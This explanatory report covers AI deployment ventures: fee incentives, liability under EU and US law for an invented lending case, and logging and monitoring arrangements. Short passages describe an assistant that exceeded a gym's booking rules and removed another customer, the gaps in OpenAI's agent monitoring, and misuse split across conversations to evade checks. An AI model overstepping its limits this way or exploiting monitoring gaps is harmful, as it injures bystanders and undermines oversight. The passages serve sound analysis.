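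Payment for results appeals to mid-sized companies. A manufacturer with no AI specialists can't easily tell a good proposal from a bad one, but if Ode gets paid only when costs fall, it has a reason to turn down projects it expects to fail. Private equity owners also like to see a definite gain before they pay.

The two sides must first agree on what would have happened without the system. Parekh writes that Chamberlain expects $500 million of yearly revenue by 2030 from a "digital doorman" business that Ode is helping to build, up from an earlier projection of no more than $160 million. If Ode's fee were a share of the extra $340 million, the companies would have to decide how much of it came from the work of Ode's engineers and how much from selling more cameras. Blackstone has invested in both companies, so it would have an interest on each side of that negotiation. Chamberlain's payment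 terms with Ode are not public.

The doorman product recognises familiar faces. A visitor it misidentifies has no contract with Chamberlain or Ode, and the mistake may not reduce revenue. A fee based on revenue would give Ode's engineers no direct reason to prevent such mistakes.

### The multitask problem

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general form of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier economic models of pay mostly treated work as a single task, so a stronger reward produced more effort. Holmström and Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. The more a school pays teachers for test scores, for example, the more time they will spend on what the test covers and the less on curiosity or clear speech.

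In their model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured work. When the employer can measure the first of two tasks but not the second, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes tiring by itself. The denominator reduces the bonus if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is unreliable (σ²).

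If saving hours and testing for rare faults compete for an engineer's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus for hours saved is smaller than it would be without testing. If testing is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero and the customer should pay a flat fee. This assumes the engineer will do some testing without a reward, out of professional pride or interest, which Holmström and Milgrom thought realistic for many jobs.

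### A fee for hours saved

Suppose a venture has ten weeks of engineers' time left on its project at the physician practices. Each week the engineers spend extending the system saves clinicians 1,000 hours. Each hour saved is worth $100 to the practices, and they pay the venture $40 for it. The engineers can instead spend some of the weeks testing for a rare error that would cost the practices and their patients $12.5 million. The chance of this error is 8% with no further testing, and every two weeks of testing halves it. These figures are invented.

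| Weeks of testing | Venture's fee | Value of hours saved | Average loss from the error | Value minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $320,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | $240,000 | $600,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 6 | $160,000 | $400,000 | $125,000 | $275,000 |

The venture earns most if its engineers do no testing, but four weeks of testing is the best of these choices for everyone combined. With no testing, the practices lose $400,000 on average after paying the fee, although there is a 92% chance that the error won't occur and the project will look like a great success.

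The next table shows the venture's average income under each change the practices could make to the contract, with the venture's best choice in bold.

| Contract | No testing | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee only | **$400,000** | $320,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Fee, with a $1 million penalty for the error | **$320,000** | $280,000 | $220,000 | $150,000 |
| Fee, with a $5 million penalty | $0 | $120,000 | **$140,000** | $110,000 |
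| Fee held back, and lost if the error occurs | **$368,000** | $307,000 | $235,000 | $158,000 |
| Fee due only after a safety test that takes four weeks' work to pass | $0 | $0 | **$240,000** | $160,000 |

A penalty of $1 million would not change what the venture does, because the venture saves more by skipping the tests than it expects to lose. With a $5 million penalty, the venture bears 40% of the loss, matching its share of the gain, and chooses four weeks of testing. But that penalty is more than twelve times the largest fee the venture could earn from the project. Few suppliers would sign such a contract, and after an error the two sides would probably argue about who caused it.

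Delayed payment fails here for a similar reason, since the venture can lose only its fee. It works better against common faults. Suppose that, without testing, there is a 50% chance that clinicians give up on the system within a year, and that every two weeks of testing also halves this chance. If the venture loses its whole fee when they give up, it expects to make $200,000 with no testing, $240,000 with two weeks and $210,000 with four, so it will choose two weeks. A delay also gives slow faults time to appear, and withholding money is easier than recovering it.

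The required test gets the four weeks of work done without waiting for anyone to get hurt. But the engineers will aim to pass that particular test, so clinicians should choose some of the cases and keep them from the engineers until the end. The venture would also ask for a higher fee, and the practices could pay up to about $58 an hour without losing money on average.

A fee for hours saved discourages human approval as well as testing. If 100 clinicians each spend 15 minutes a day checking the system's billing codes over 240 working days, they use 6,000 hours a year. At a fee of $40 per hour saved, the venture would collect $240,000 more a year if they stopped checking. The contract can easily remove this incentive by excluding time spent on required checks from the calculation.

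### Why engineers on site may make systems safer

The numerical example assumes that time spent saving hours is time lost to testing, but some work serves both purposes. An engineer who has sat beside a billing clerk for a month knows both how to speed up the coding and which codes clerks confuse. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is then negative, and a stronger reward for hours saved leads to more testing. The assumption that the tasks compete is more reasonable near a deadline, when the engineers have learned most of what they need and are deciding how to spend the last few weeks.

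Engineers on site can also notice faults that an outside tester wouldn't think to look for. They might see clinicians approving codes without reading them, or find that one clinic uses an abbreviation differently from the rest. At Ode, they work beside Anthropic's engineers, so they could report a problem with Claude to the people who train it within a day. A consultancy without such ties may have to go through customer support.

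OpenAI tries to encourage this. *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a London job advertisement from OpenAI, says that engineers will measure their success by adoption, effect on the customer's work, and feedback from evaluations that changes OpenAI's plans for its products and models. The healthcare advertisement lists the same first two measures, but its third includes acceptance criteria and readiness for launch. It also mentions performance bonuses but doesn't say how OpenAI calculates them.

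Other phrases in the London advertisement suggest that speed comes first. Engineers are expected to "adjust plans to protect delivery" and to "spot risks early and adjust without slowing down". Many risks can be handled without slowing down, but an engineer who finds that a credit tool rejects reliable borrowers may need to delay it. Job advertisements are weak evidence of how people behave at work. Records of how often engineers postponed a release, and of what happened to those engineers afterwards, would be much better evidence.

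### Who keeps the know-how

An engineer who reports a fault to the developer also passes on information about the customer. In a letter to shareholders on 3 August 2026, Karp wrote that many companies building language models intend "to capture the means of production of their purported partners", The Stack reported. On an earnings call that day, he told investors that customers were paying AI developers to "migrate your IP, your know-how, your expertise to their model", Cloud Wars reported. In his view, the developers would then build competing businesses that didn't need the customers or their employees.

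Karp was also advertising Palantir's software, which lets customers switch between models and keep control of their data. Barchart's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says Frontier AI Labs Will Steal Your IP* (2026) points out that fear of the developers helps Palantir sell it. Palantir's engineers also learn customers' methods, because they work inside those customers' businesses.

His warning combines two ways know-how could leave a company. One is that a developer could train its next model on a customer's documents. Taylor told the same investors that customers' secrets were becoming training data for all future models, but he gave no example in his prepared remarks. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) that takes Karp's side notes that OpenAI and Anthropic promise commercial customers not to train on their data. If either company broke that promise, it would risk lawsuits and the loss of its most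 profitable customers.

The other way is through the engineers, because a promise not to train on documents doesn't cover what an engineer remembers or rebuilds. On this point, OpenAI confirms part of what Karp says. In its announcement of DeployCo, the company promises to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take the lessons to more organisations. OpenAI's *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes a team that turns "raw customer signal" into software and products.

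Consultants have always carried ideas from one client to the next, and clients pay for this. BBVA's team presumably gained from methods that the OpenAI engineer had learned on other projects. How much this harms a client depends on what the engineer carries away and who receives it. BBVA loses little if other companies learn to use agents to check other agents, since this is a general technique. But the warning signs that its analysts look for in a company's accounts may be part of what makes the bank good at lending.

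Anthropic is more likely to compete directly with a software company than with a physician group, since it could build a version of the company's product but is unlikely to open clinics. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Hg have agreed to create their European company, which Stanciuc says would mainly target software companies. Its engineers would learn how to improve the kinds of products that Anthropic might later want to sell.

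The competitor that benefits could also be another customer. Parekh writes that Ode's engineers are mapping how auditors work at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, so that AI agents can take over some steps. The firms compete. Blackstone has a majority stake in Citrin Cooperman, and Hellman & Friedman has invested in Baker Tilly. If the same engineers moved between them, each firm's methods could end up in the other's system without Anthropic learning anything.

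Test cases are the hardest material to divide between the customer and the developer. The developer needs them to fix a fault, but a good set also shows how an expert decides each case. A customer that forbids engineers to share anything with the developer protects its methods but leaves the fault in place for every other customer.

A contract can partly separate what engineers learn about the model from what they learn about the client. Citrin Cooperman could let Ode's engineers tell Anthropic that Claude overlooks reversed payments in long ledgers, and demonstrate the fault with an invented ledger. The same contract could forbid them to share the firm's real ledgers or the list of warning signs its auditors look for, and bar them from working for Baker Tilly for a year.

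## Legal responsibility for a system built by a venture

A venture's customers can protect themselves in their contracts. But a loan applicant rejected by the finished system has no contract with the venture or the model's developer, so they depend on the law to determine who must explain the decision and who must pay if it was wrong.

In this invented example, a venture builds a system that scores consumers for loans, and a European lender uses it. The system uses a frontier developer's model to analyze applicants' bank statements, and the model often misclassifies regular payments to relatives abroad as debt repayments. The venture's engineers missed this because only 20 of the 3,000 past applications they used for testing came from people who made such payments. The lender's loan officers review every rejection, but they have two minutes for each one and almost always accept the score.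 In the system's first year of use, the lender rejects 500 people who would have repaid their loans, most of them from immigrant families.

### Causing harm, answering for it and paying for it

The developer, the venture and the lender all helped cause the rejections. Most of the 500 applicants would have received their loans if the model had read the payments correctly, or the engineers had tested more such cases, or the loan officers had had more time.

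A person is accountable if someone can require them to explain what they did and can judge the explanation. A person is liable if the law can make them pay. A delivery company may be liable for an accident one of its drivers caused, even though its managers did nothing wrong. An engineer may have to account to her employer for a poor test without owing anyone money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation, so they are easy to confuse.

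Accountability is hard to establish when many people have worked on a system. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, called this the problem of many hands, a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson had applied to governments. The people whose acts most directly cause harm often did not make the important decisions. In the lending case, a loan officer clicks "reject", but an engineer chose the test cases a year earlier. Nissenbaum also criticised software companies for owning their products while refusing liability for them. She wanted to separate accountability from liability, since a company can compensate a victim without anyone finding out who decided what.

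Nissenbaum and three colleagues applied the argument to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Often no single person at a company is responsible for every decision about a system, which also depends on software from other firms. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended this to whole supply chains in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). They pointed out that harm can come from how several companies' products work together, and that each company may know little about anyone beyond its immediate suppliers and customers. Outsiders often know even less, and according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to document how the companies in these chains are connected.

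*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that a company using an AI system may not hear about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier does not know about it, or because it arises only when the suppliers' products are combined. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

By that standard, the venture would bear much of the responsibility for the rejected loans, because its engineers could have caught the fault by adding a few hundred applications to their test. The developer would bear more if other customers had already reported the misreading. The lender would also bear some, because it set the two-minute limit and could have stopped using the system at any time. The law is less flexible and mostly assigns duties by role.

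### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats scoring consumers for credit as a high-risk use. The rule doesn't cover loans to companies, so BBVA's credit risk tool would count as high-risk only if it scored individuals. According to Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so an American venture that did this would also have to comply.

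Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The lender is clearly a deployer, but it may also be the provider.

| How the lender gets the system | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| It buys a scoring product that the venture sells under the venture's name | Venture | Lender |
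| The venture builds a system to order, and the lender puts it into service under the lender's name | Probably the lender | Lender |
| It puts its own name on a scoring product that the venture already sells | Lender, though a contract can divide the duties differently | Lender |
| It substantially modifies the venture's product | Lender | Lender |
| Its staff set up a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, to score applicants | Lender | Lender |

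Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a system that somebody else made if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Systems built to order are likely to cause the most trouble, because DeployCo and Ode build inside the customer's own software. If a lender's name is on such a system, the lender probably takes on the provider's duties, even if nobody on its staff can explain how it works. A venture could therefore avoid those duties by leaving its name off the product, and a careful lender would insist on including the venture's name.

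The provider has the harder job. It must assess the risks, write technical documentation, check the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. For credit scoring, it certifies its own compliance. If the venture uses an existing model and doesn't train it further, the Act's rules on data quality apply only to the test data. As provider, the venture in the example would probably still violate this narrower rule, since 20 applications out of 3,000 can hardly represent people who send money abroad.

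Measuring the problem properly might require knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to let providers and deployers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. However, it does not require a deployer like the lender to check for bias.

Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, although a bank can keep them with the records that financial law already requires. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system and, under Article 27, assess in advance how the system could affect their fundamental rights. The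 loan officers may have the authority to overrule a score, but they have two minutes for each file, so the lender would struggle to show that it had supported them properly.

The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 53 requires it to document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't have to test the lender's system, but if it knew that its model regularly misread payments to relatives, it should probably have told the venture.

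The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the venture would become the provider of a modified model only if it used more than a third of the original's training compute to retrain it. A project for one lender would need far less than that.

The Omnibus also changed suppliers' duties to the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the provider and any firm that supplies it with a model, tools or services must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. If the lender is the provider, it can use this rule to get documentation from the venture. If someone else turns a firm's ordinary system into a high-risk one, the firm must share its technical documentation and any known failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine.

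### What the delay means for the applicants

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this for a broad pause. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025.

Systems released before the new date may be exempt for much longer. If the lender's system goes live in March 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a venture could release a standard scoring product just before the deadline and keep installing it for new lenders. The venture would then have a reason to avoid major improvements, including changes that would make the scores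 fairer.

However, AI developers regularly retire old models, which may end the exemption sooner. When the developer retires the lender's model, the venture will have to replace it, and the regulation doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. A regulator could reasonably decide that it does if the lender's scores change noticeably. The venture might reply that the permissions, instructions and review steps are the same as before.

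The 500 applicants have other rights in the meantime, mostly against the lender. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in services such as loans, including unintended discrimination that the lender cannot justify. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, applicants can also ask the lender to explain an automated assessment and to have a person review it.

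The AI Act gives the loan applicants no compensation, and any fines go to public funds. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a refused loan. The applicants would therefore sue the lender, which could try to recover its costs from the venture.

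### How ownership affects supervision and fines in the EU

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, it also has sole authority over the provider of a system if the same company, or companies in the same "undertaking", developed both the system and the model. In EU competition law, two companies form one undertaking if one has decisive influence over the other's conduct.

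OpenAI says it controls DeployCo, so the AI Office would probably supervise a scoring product that DeployCo sold under its own name. Anthropic appears to own about 20% of Ode, so a national authority would probably supervise Ode's version, unless Anthropic has vetoes or other rights that give it decisive influence. In both cases, the lender is outside the developer's undertaking, and national authorities still supervise the lender's use of the system. If the lender is the provider, the national financial supervisor normally supervises it as both provider and deployer.

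A national authority that suspects a fault in DeployCo's product has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it does act, it can examine OpenAI's model and DeployCo's tests together. A national authority investigating Ode can begin at once, but it may need the AI Office's help to get information about Claude.

Ownership also affects the largest possible fine. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of an undertaking's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. If courts define an undertaking here as they do in competition law, DeployCo's maximum would depend on OpenAI's revenue as well as its own. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion. If Ode is a separate undertaking, its maximum is €15 million until its yearly revenue passes €500 million. The lower of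 the two figures applies to small and some mid-sized companies, and Ode might qualify. An actual fine for 500 wrongly rejected loans would be much smaller than $1.5 billion, but OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic to worry about a serious breach by its venture.

### California and New York

Now suppose the lender and its applicants are in the United States. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier developers. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, explains that California's law imposes duties on model developers rather than on businesses that use AI tools with their customers.

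The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

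SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. DeployCo is therefore an affiliate of OpenAI, while Ode is an affiliate of Anthropic only if Anthropic controls it. But affiliate status matters only for the $500 million test, which adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. DeployCo has no duties of its own under the law unless it trains a frontier model, and adapting an existing model for a lender would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to do that.

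The law firm Steptoe writes that affiliates could include major investors. Under the definition, only investors with control would qualify, so the minority investors in either venture would not normally count as affiliates.

The rejected loans are also far outside the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Even a lending error that cost applicants $2 billion would not qualify unless the model had also done one of these things.

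A developer could slightly extend its own obligations through its published plan. If OpenAI promised in that plan to check DeployCo's installations for catastrophic risks and then didn't, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That would do little for a customer whose system had an ordinary fault.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current form comes from the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which uses the same definitions of affiliate and catastrophic risk as California's law. The bill counts a joint venture as a "person", so the act would cover one that trained its own frontier model. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The act gives injured people no new right to sue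 and leaves the developer free to argue that another company was responsible.

RAISE will also require large developers to disclose some of their owners, with a threshold of 5% for private companies and 50% for publicly traded ones. The rule does not cover developers' stakes in other companies, so it will not require Anthropic to disclose its stake in Ode.

American applicants would have to rely on older laws. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lending discrimination by race or national origin and requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Federal agencies have retreated from cases of unintended discrimination since an executive order in 2025, but some states have not. In July 2025, Earnest Operations, a student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's claims that its AI underwriting put Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants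 at risk of unfair treatment.

The firm that builds a system is harder to sue than the lender, but it isn't immune. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. A rejected borrower might try the same argument against DeployCo or Ode, though credit law defines the responsible parties differently from employment law.

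A developer also does not owe a venture's debts just because it owns shares, whether 20% or 70%. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable merely because it controlled the subsidiary that owned a polluting plant, but could be liable if it had run the plant itself. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would face a greater risk of liability if its managers had ordered DeployCo to release the lending system without more tests. Anthropic could face a claim if one of its engineers in Ode's team had chosen the test cases, since employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. Both developers therefore have a legal reason to stay out of a project's details, even though their engineers may know the most about the model's faults.

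| Question | DeployCo, controlled by OpenAI | Ode, if Anthropic has about 20% of the votes and no special rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the venture as a provider in the EU? | AI Office | National authority |
| Whose revenue sets the limit on an EU fine? | Probably OpenAI's and DeployCo's together | Probably Ode's alone |
| Is the venture an affiliate in California and New York? | Yes, but this gives it no duties | No |
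| Does the developer owe the venture's debts as a shareholder? | Normally no | Normally no |

### What contracts add

Developers set conditions on how customers may use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 lists loan approvals and creditworthiness among its high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review the output, but only when it goes to consumers. It is debatable whether the requirement covers a score that only loan officers see.

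The lender in the example has a person review every rejection, so it could argue that it complied with either policy. A usage policy could specify how long a review should take or how often reviewers should disagree with the system, but neither developer's policy does. If a lender breaks the policy, the developer has a reason to end the lender's access and a defence if somebody sues, but the rejected applicants gain no rights because they are not parties to the agreement.

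An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against claims that the developer's services infringed intellectual property. Neither made a similar promise about discrimination claims. The terms also capped most of each developer's liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and the contracts that DeployCo and Ode sign with their customers are private.

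Suppose the 500 rejections cost the lender €6 million in compensation, legal fees and a review of old applications. It paid the venture €2 million over the previous year, and the venture paid the developer €300,000 for using the model. Both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. The figures are invented, except for the developers' shareholdings of about 71% and 20%, which are estimates from press reports. If the lender and the venture each recover as much as their contracts allow, the parties share the cost as follows.

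| Who bears the cost | With DeployCo | With Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | €4.0 million | €4.0 million |
| Developer, as supplier of the model | €0.3 million | €0.3 million |
| Developer, through its shares in the venture | €1.2 million | €0.3 million |
| The venture's other shareholders | €0.5 million | €1.4 million |

The lender bears two thirds of the cost even if it wins every argument about fault. If DeployCo is earning less than the guaranteed return, OpenAI may also have to make up some or all of the €0.5 million that its partners would otherwise lose. Many European countries do not let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, so the lender could recover more if it proved that the engineers had known about the defect and released the system anyway.

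Members of the Claude Partner Network must also defend Anthropic against claims that Anthropic did not directly cause. If Ode joined on the standard terms and the rejected applicants sued Anthropic, Ode would have to pay for the defence, and the two companies might then dispute whether the model's misreading or the engineers' testing had caused the harm. An Ode engineer who found evidence against the model would help Ode's case but harm Anthropic, one of Ode's founders.

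Insurance can pay for losses that a venture could not afford, and insurers can ask for better testing before they sell a policy. But some insurers are reluctant to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A lender that relies on its supplier's insurance should find out whether the policy covers discrimination by an AI system, since the venture may have a valid insurance certificate even if its policy excludes such claims.

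### Deloitte Australia's refund

A dispute over a consultant's report gives some idea of how such contracts work in practice. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. CFO Dive puts the contract at about A$440,000. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, then found that it cited academic works that did not exist and alerted the media, Fortune (2025) reported. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

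The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published its letters with Deloitte in *Documents released under FOI*. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it acknowledged to the Department of Finance that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling her department that AI had caused them.

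Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She argued that this payment depended on the report meeting professional standards, and that Deloitte had admitted to breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Deloitte refunded the instalment, about 22% of the contract's value. The department did not have to prove that the false references had caused it any loss, because the contract tied the payment to the quality of the work. A lender could do the same by making a venture's last payment depend on agreed tests, including some on applicants who send money abroad.

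The refund was a form of liability, but Deloitte was slower to explain what had happened. It took an outside researcher and a journalist's enquiry to get an explanation, and Deloitte gave its account of the cause to a different department. In its covering letter for the corrected report in September, Deloitte recorded the agreed use of AI on the code but did not mention AI in connection with the citations. It stood by its findings and recommendations throughout.

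Deloitte's letters also include limits on liability that a venture's customer might face. An approved Australian scheme caps the firm's liability, and each firm in Deloitte's worldwide network is liable only for its own acts. The letters include no claim against the company whose model produced the errors. Deloitte had signed the contract and delivered the report, so the department did not need to work out how much of the failure was due to the model.

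In the lending case, the lender would be in the department's position. A 22% refund on its €2 million contract would give it about €440,000, and the applicants would get none of it. The applicants would also find the fault much harder to prove than Rudge did. He could show that a book did not exist, but an applicant who sends money to her parents sees only her own rejection and cannot compare it with the other 499.

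## What each party can see once a system is in use

Someone with all of the lender's records could notice that the system is far more likely to reject applicants who send money abroad, a pattern no single applicant can see. Whether anyone does notice depends on who holds the records, how long they keep them and whether they have a reason to look.

Logging means recording what a system does, such as the text it receives and the files it opens. Monitoring means examining that activity for signs of trouble, as it happens or later. Data retention means keeping the records for a set period. Incident reporting means telling someone who can limit the harm or prevent a repeat. A hospital could log everything its coding system does and still miss a fault for a year because nobody reads the logs. It could also find the fault within a day and not report it to anyone outside the hospital.

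### Who sees what

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a model, and the output is the model's reply. A tool action is a step the model takes in other software, such as opening a patient record or making a payment. In the table, entries in ordinary type are based on the developers' published terms, and entries in italics are inferred.

| | Developer | Venture | Customer | Regulator |
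|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and outputs** | Everything for about 30 days, or only alerts, depending on the customer's settings | *Whatever the customer lets its engineers open* | Everything it chooses to store | *Only what it asks for* |
| **Tool actions** | Actions in the requests that its monitoring covers | *What its engineers watch or log while on site* | The developer's alerts, plus its own records | *Only what it asks for* |
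| **Business results** | *How much the customer uses the model* | *Any figure that its fee depends on* | *All of them* | *Very little* |
| **Complaints** | *Those that somebody passes on* | *Those that staff mention to its engineers* | *Most of them* | *Those that people send to it directly* |
| **Harm to outsiders** | *Rarely visible* | *Rarely visible* | *Visible if the outsider complains* | *Visible through complaints and any reports the law requires* |

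Only four of the table's twenty cells are based on published terms. None of the four is in the venture's column, because the contracts that set its engineers' access are private. A venture paid for results would have a right to see some of the customer's figures, though probably not the customer's complaints.

Harm to outsiders is the hardest for anyone to see. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore her place. The user got the classes he wanted, so he had little reason to complain, and the developer's records would have looked much like those of a successful task. The other customer could see that she had lost her place but not why.

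How much the developer can see of a system's tool actions depends partly on how the engineers connect it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes automated checks on whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI can stop the agent on some types of connection but can only send an alert on others, and the monitoring does not cover one widely used interface. The checks run slightly behind the agent, so a payment may go through before OpenAI stops the agent.

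OpenAI's alerts go to the system the project's operator has registered. They include at most a category of concern, not a transcript, and OpenAI warns that they are not a complete history. The customer therefore needs its own records to find out what happened. It also needs to know where the alerts go. If a DeployCo engineer registered her own team's system and then moved to another project, the customer might never learn of an alert.

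### Why detection and confidentiality conflict

Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. A monitoring system can connect the two conversations only if it has kept a record of the first. Stolen logins raise the same problem, because a thief's requests may look unusual only when compared with the owner's usual ones.

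So somebody has to store the records, and the customers with the most sensitive work have good reasons to object. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a bank's may contain information that could move share prices. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may read such material. If a new supplier will hold it, they also have to notify their own customers and change contracts. These firms have therefore often negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. The developer can then check each exchange only in isolation, so the misuse in Houze's example would escape notice.

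OpenAI and Anthropic have settled on a similar compromise, in which the customer stores the records and the developer's software examines them, but the developer's staff don't read them. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The table gives the main options for business customers, based on OpenAI's current data terms and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Of these, the models open to business customers in general are Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

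| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and outputs | Who examines them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody at OpenAI | Automated checks on each exchange |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Automated checks across related exchanges |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Automated checks; staff only if the law requires it |
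| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, if automated checks flag the content | OpenAI's staff may read it |
| Claude Fable, default | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated checks by default |
| Claude Fable, temporary zero retention | Nobody at Anthropic | Automated checks as requests arrive |
| Claude Fable, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | Automated checks; the customer's staff review anything flagged |

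A customer needs OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and OpenAI can withdraw that approval for particular models after giving written notice. OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents doesn't qualify. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Older Claude models can still run under ordinary zero-retention agreements, though Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks.

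Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention with Fable 5 in June 2026. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it said it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI previewed its alternative a few days later. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was giving way by early September, after customers complained that they could hardly use its best models with sensitive information. The headline overstates the change, because retention is still the default. The Stack noted that customers using the new system must still store data that Anthropic's software can examine, but can choose where.

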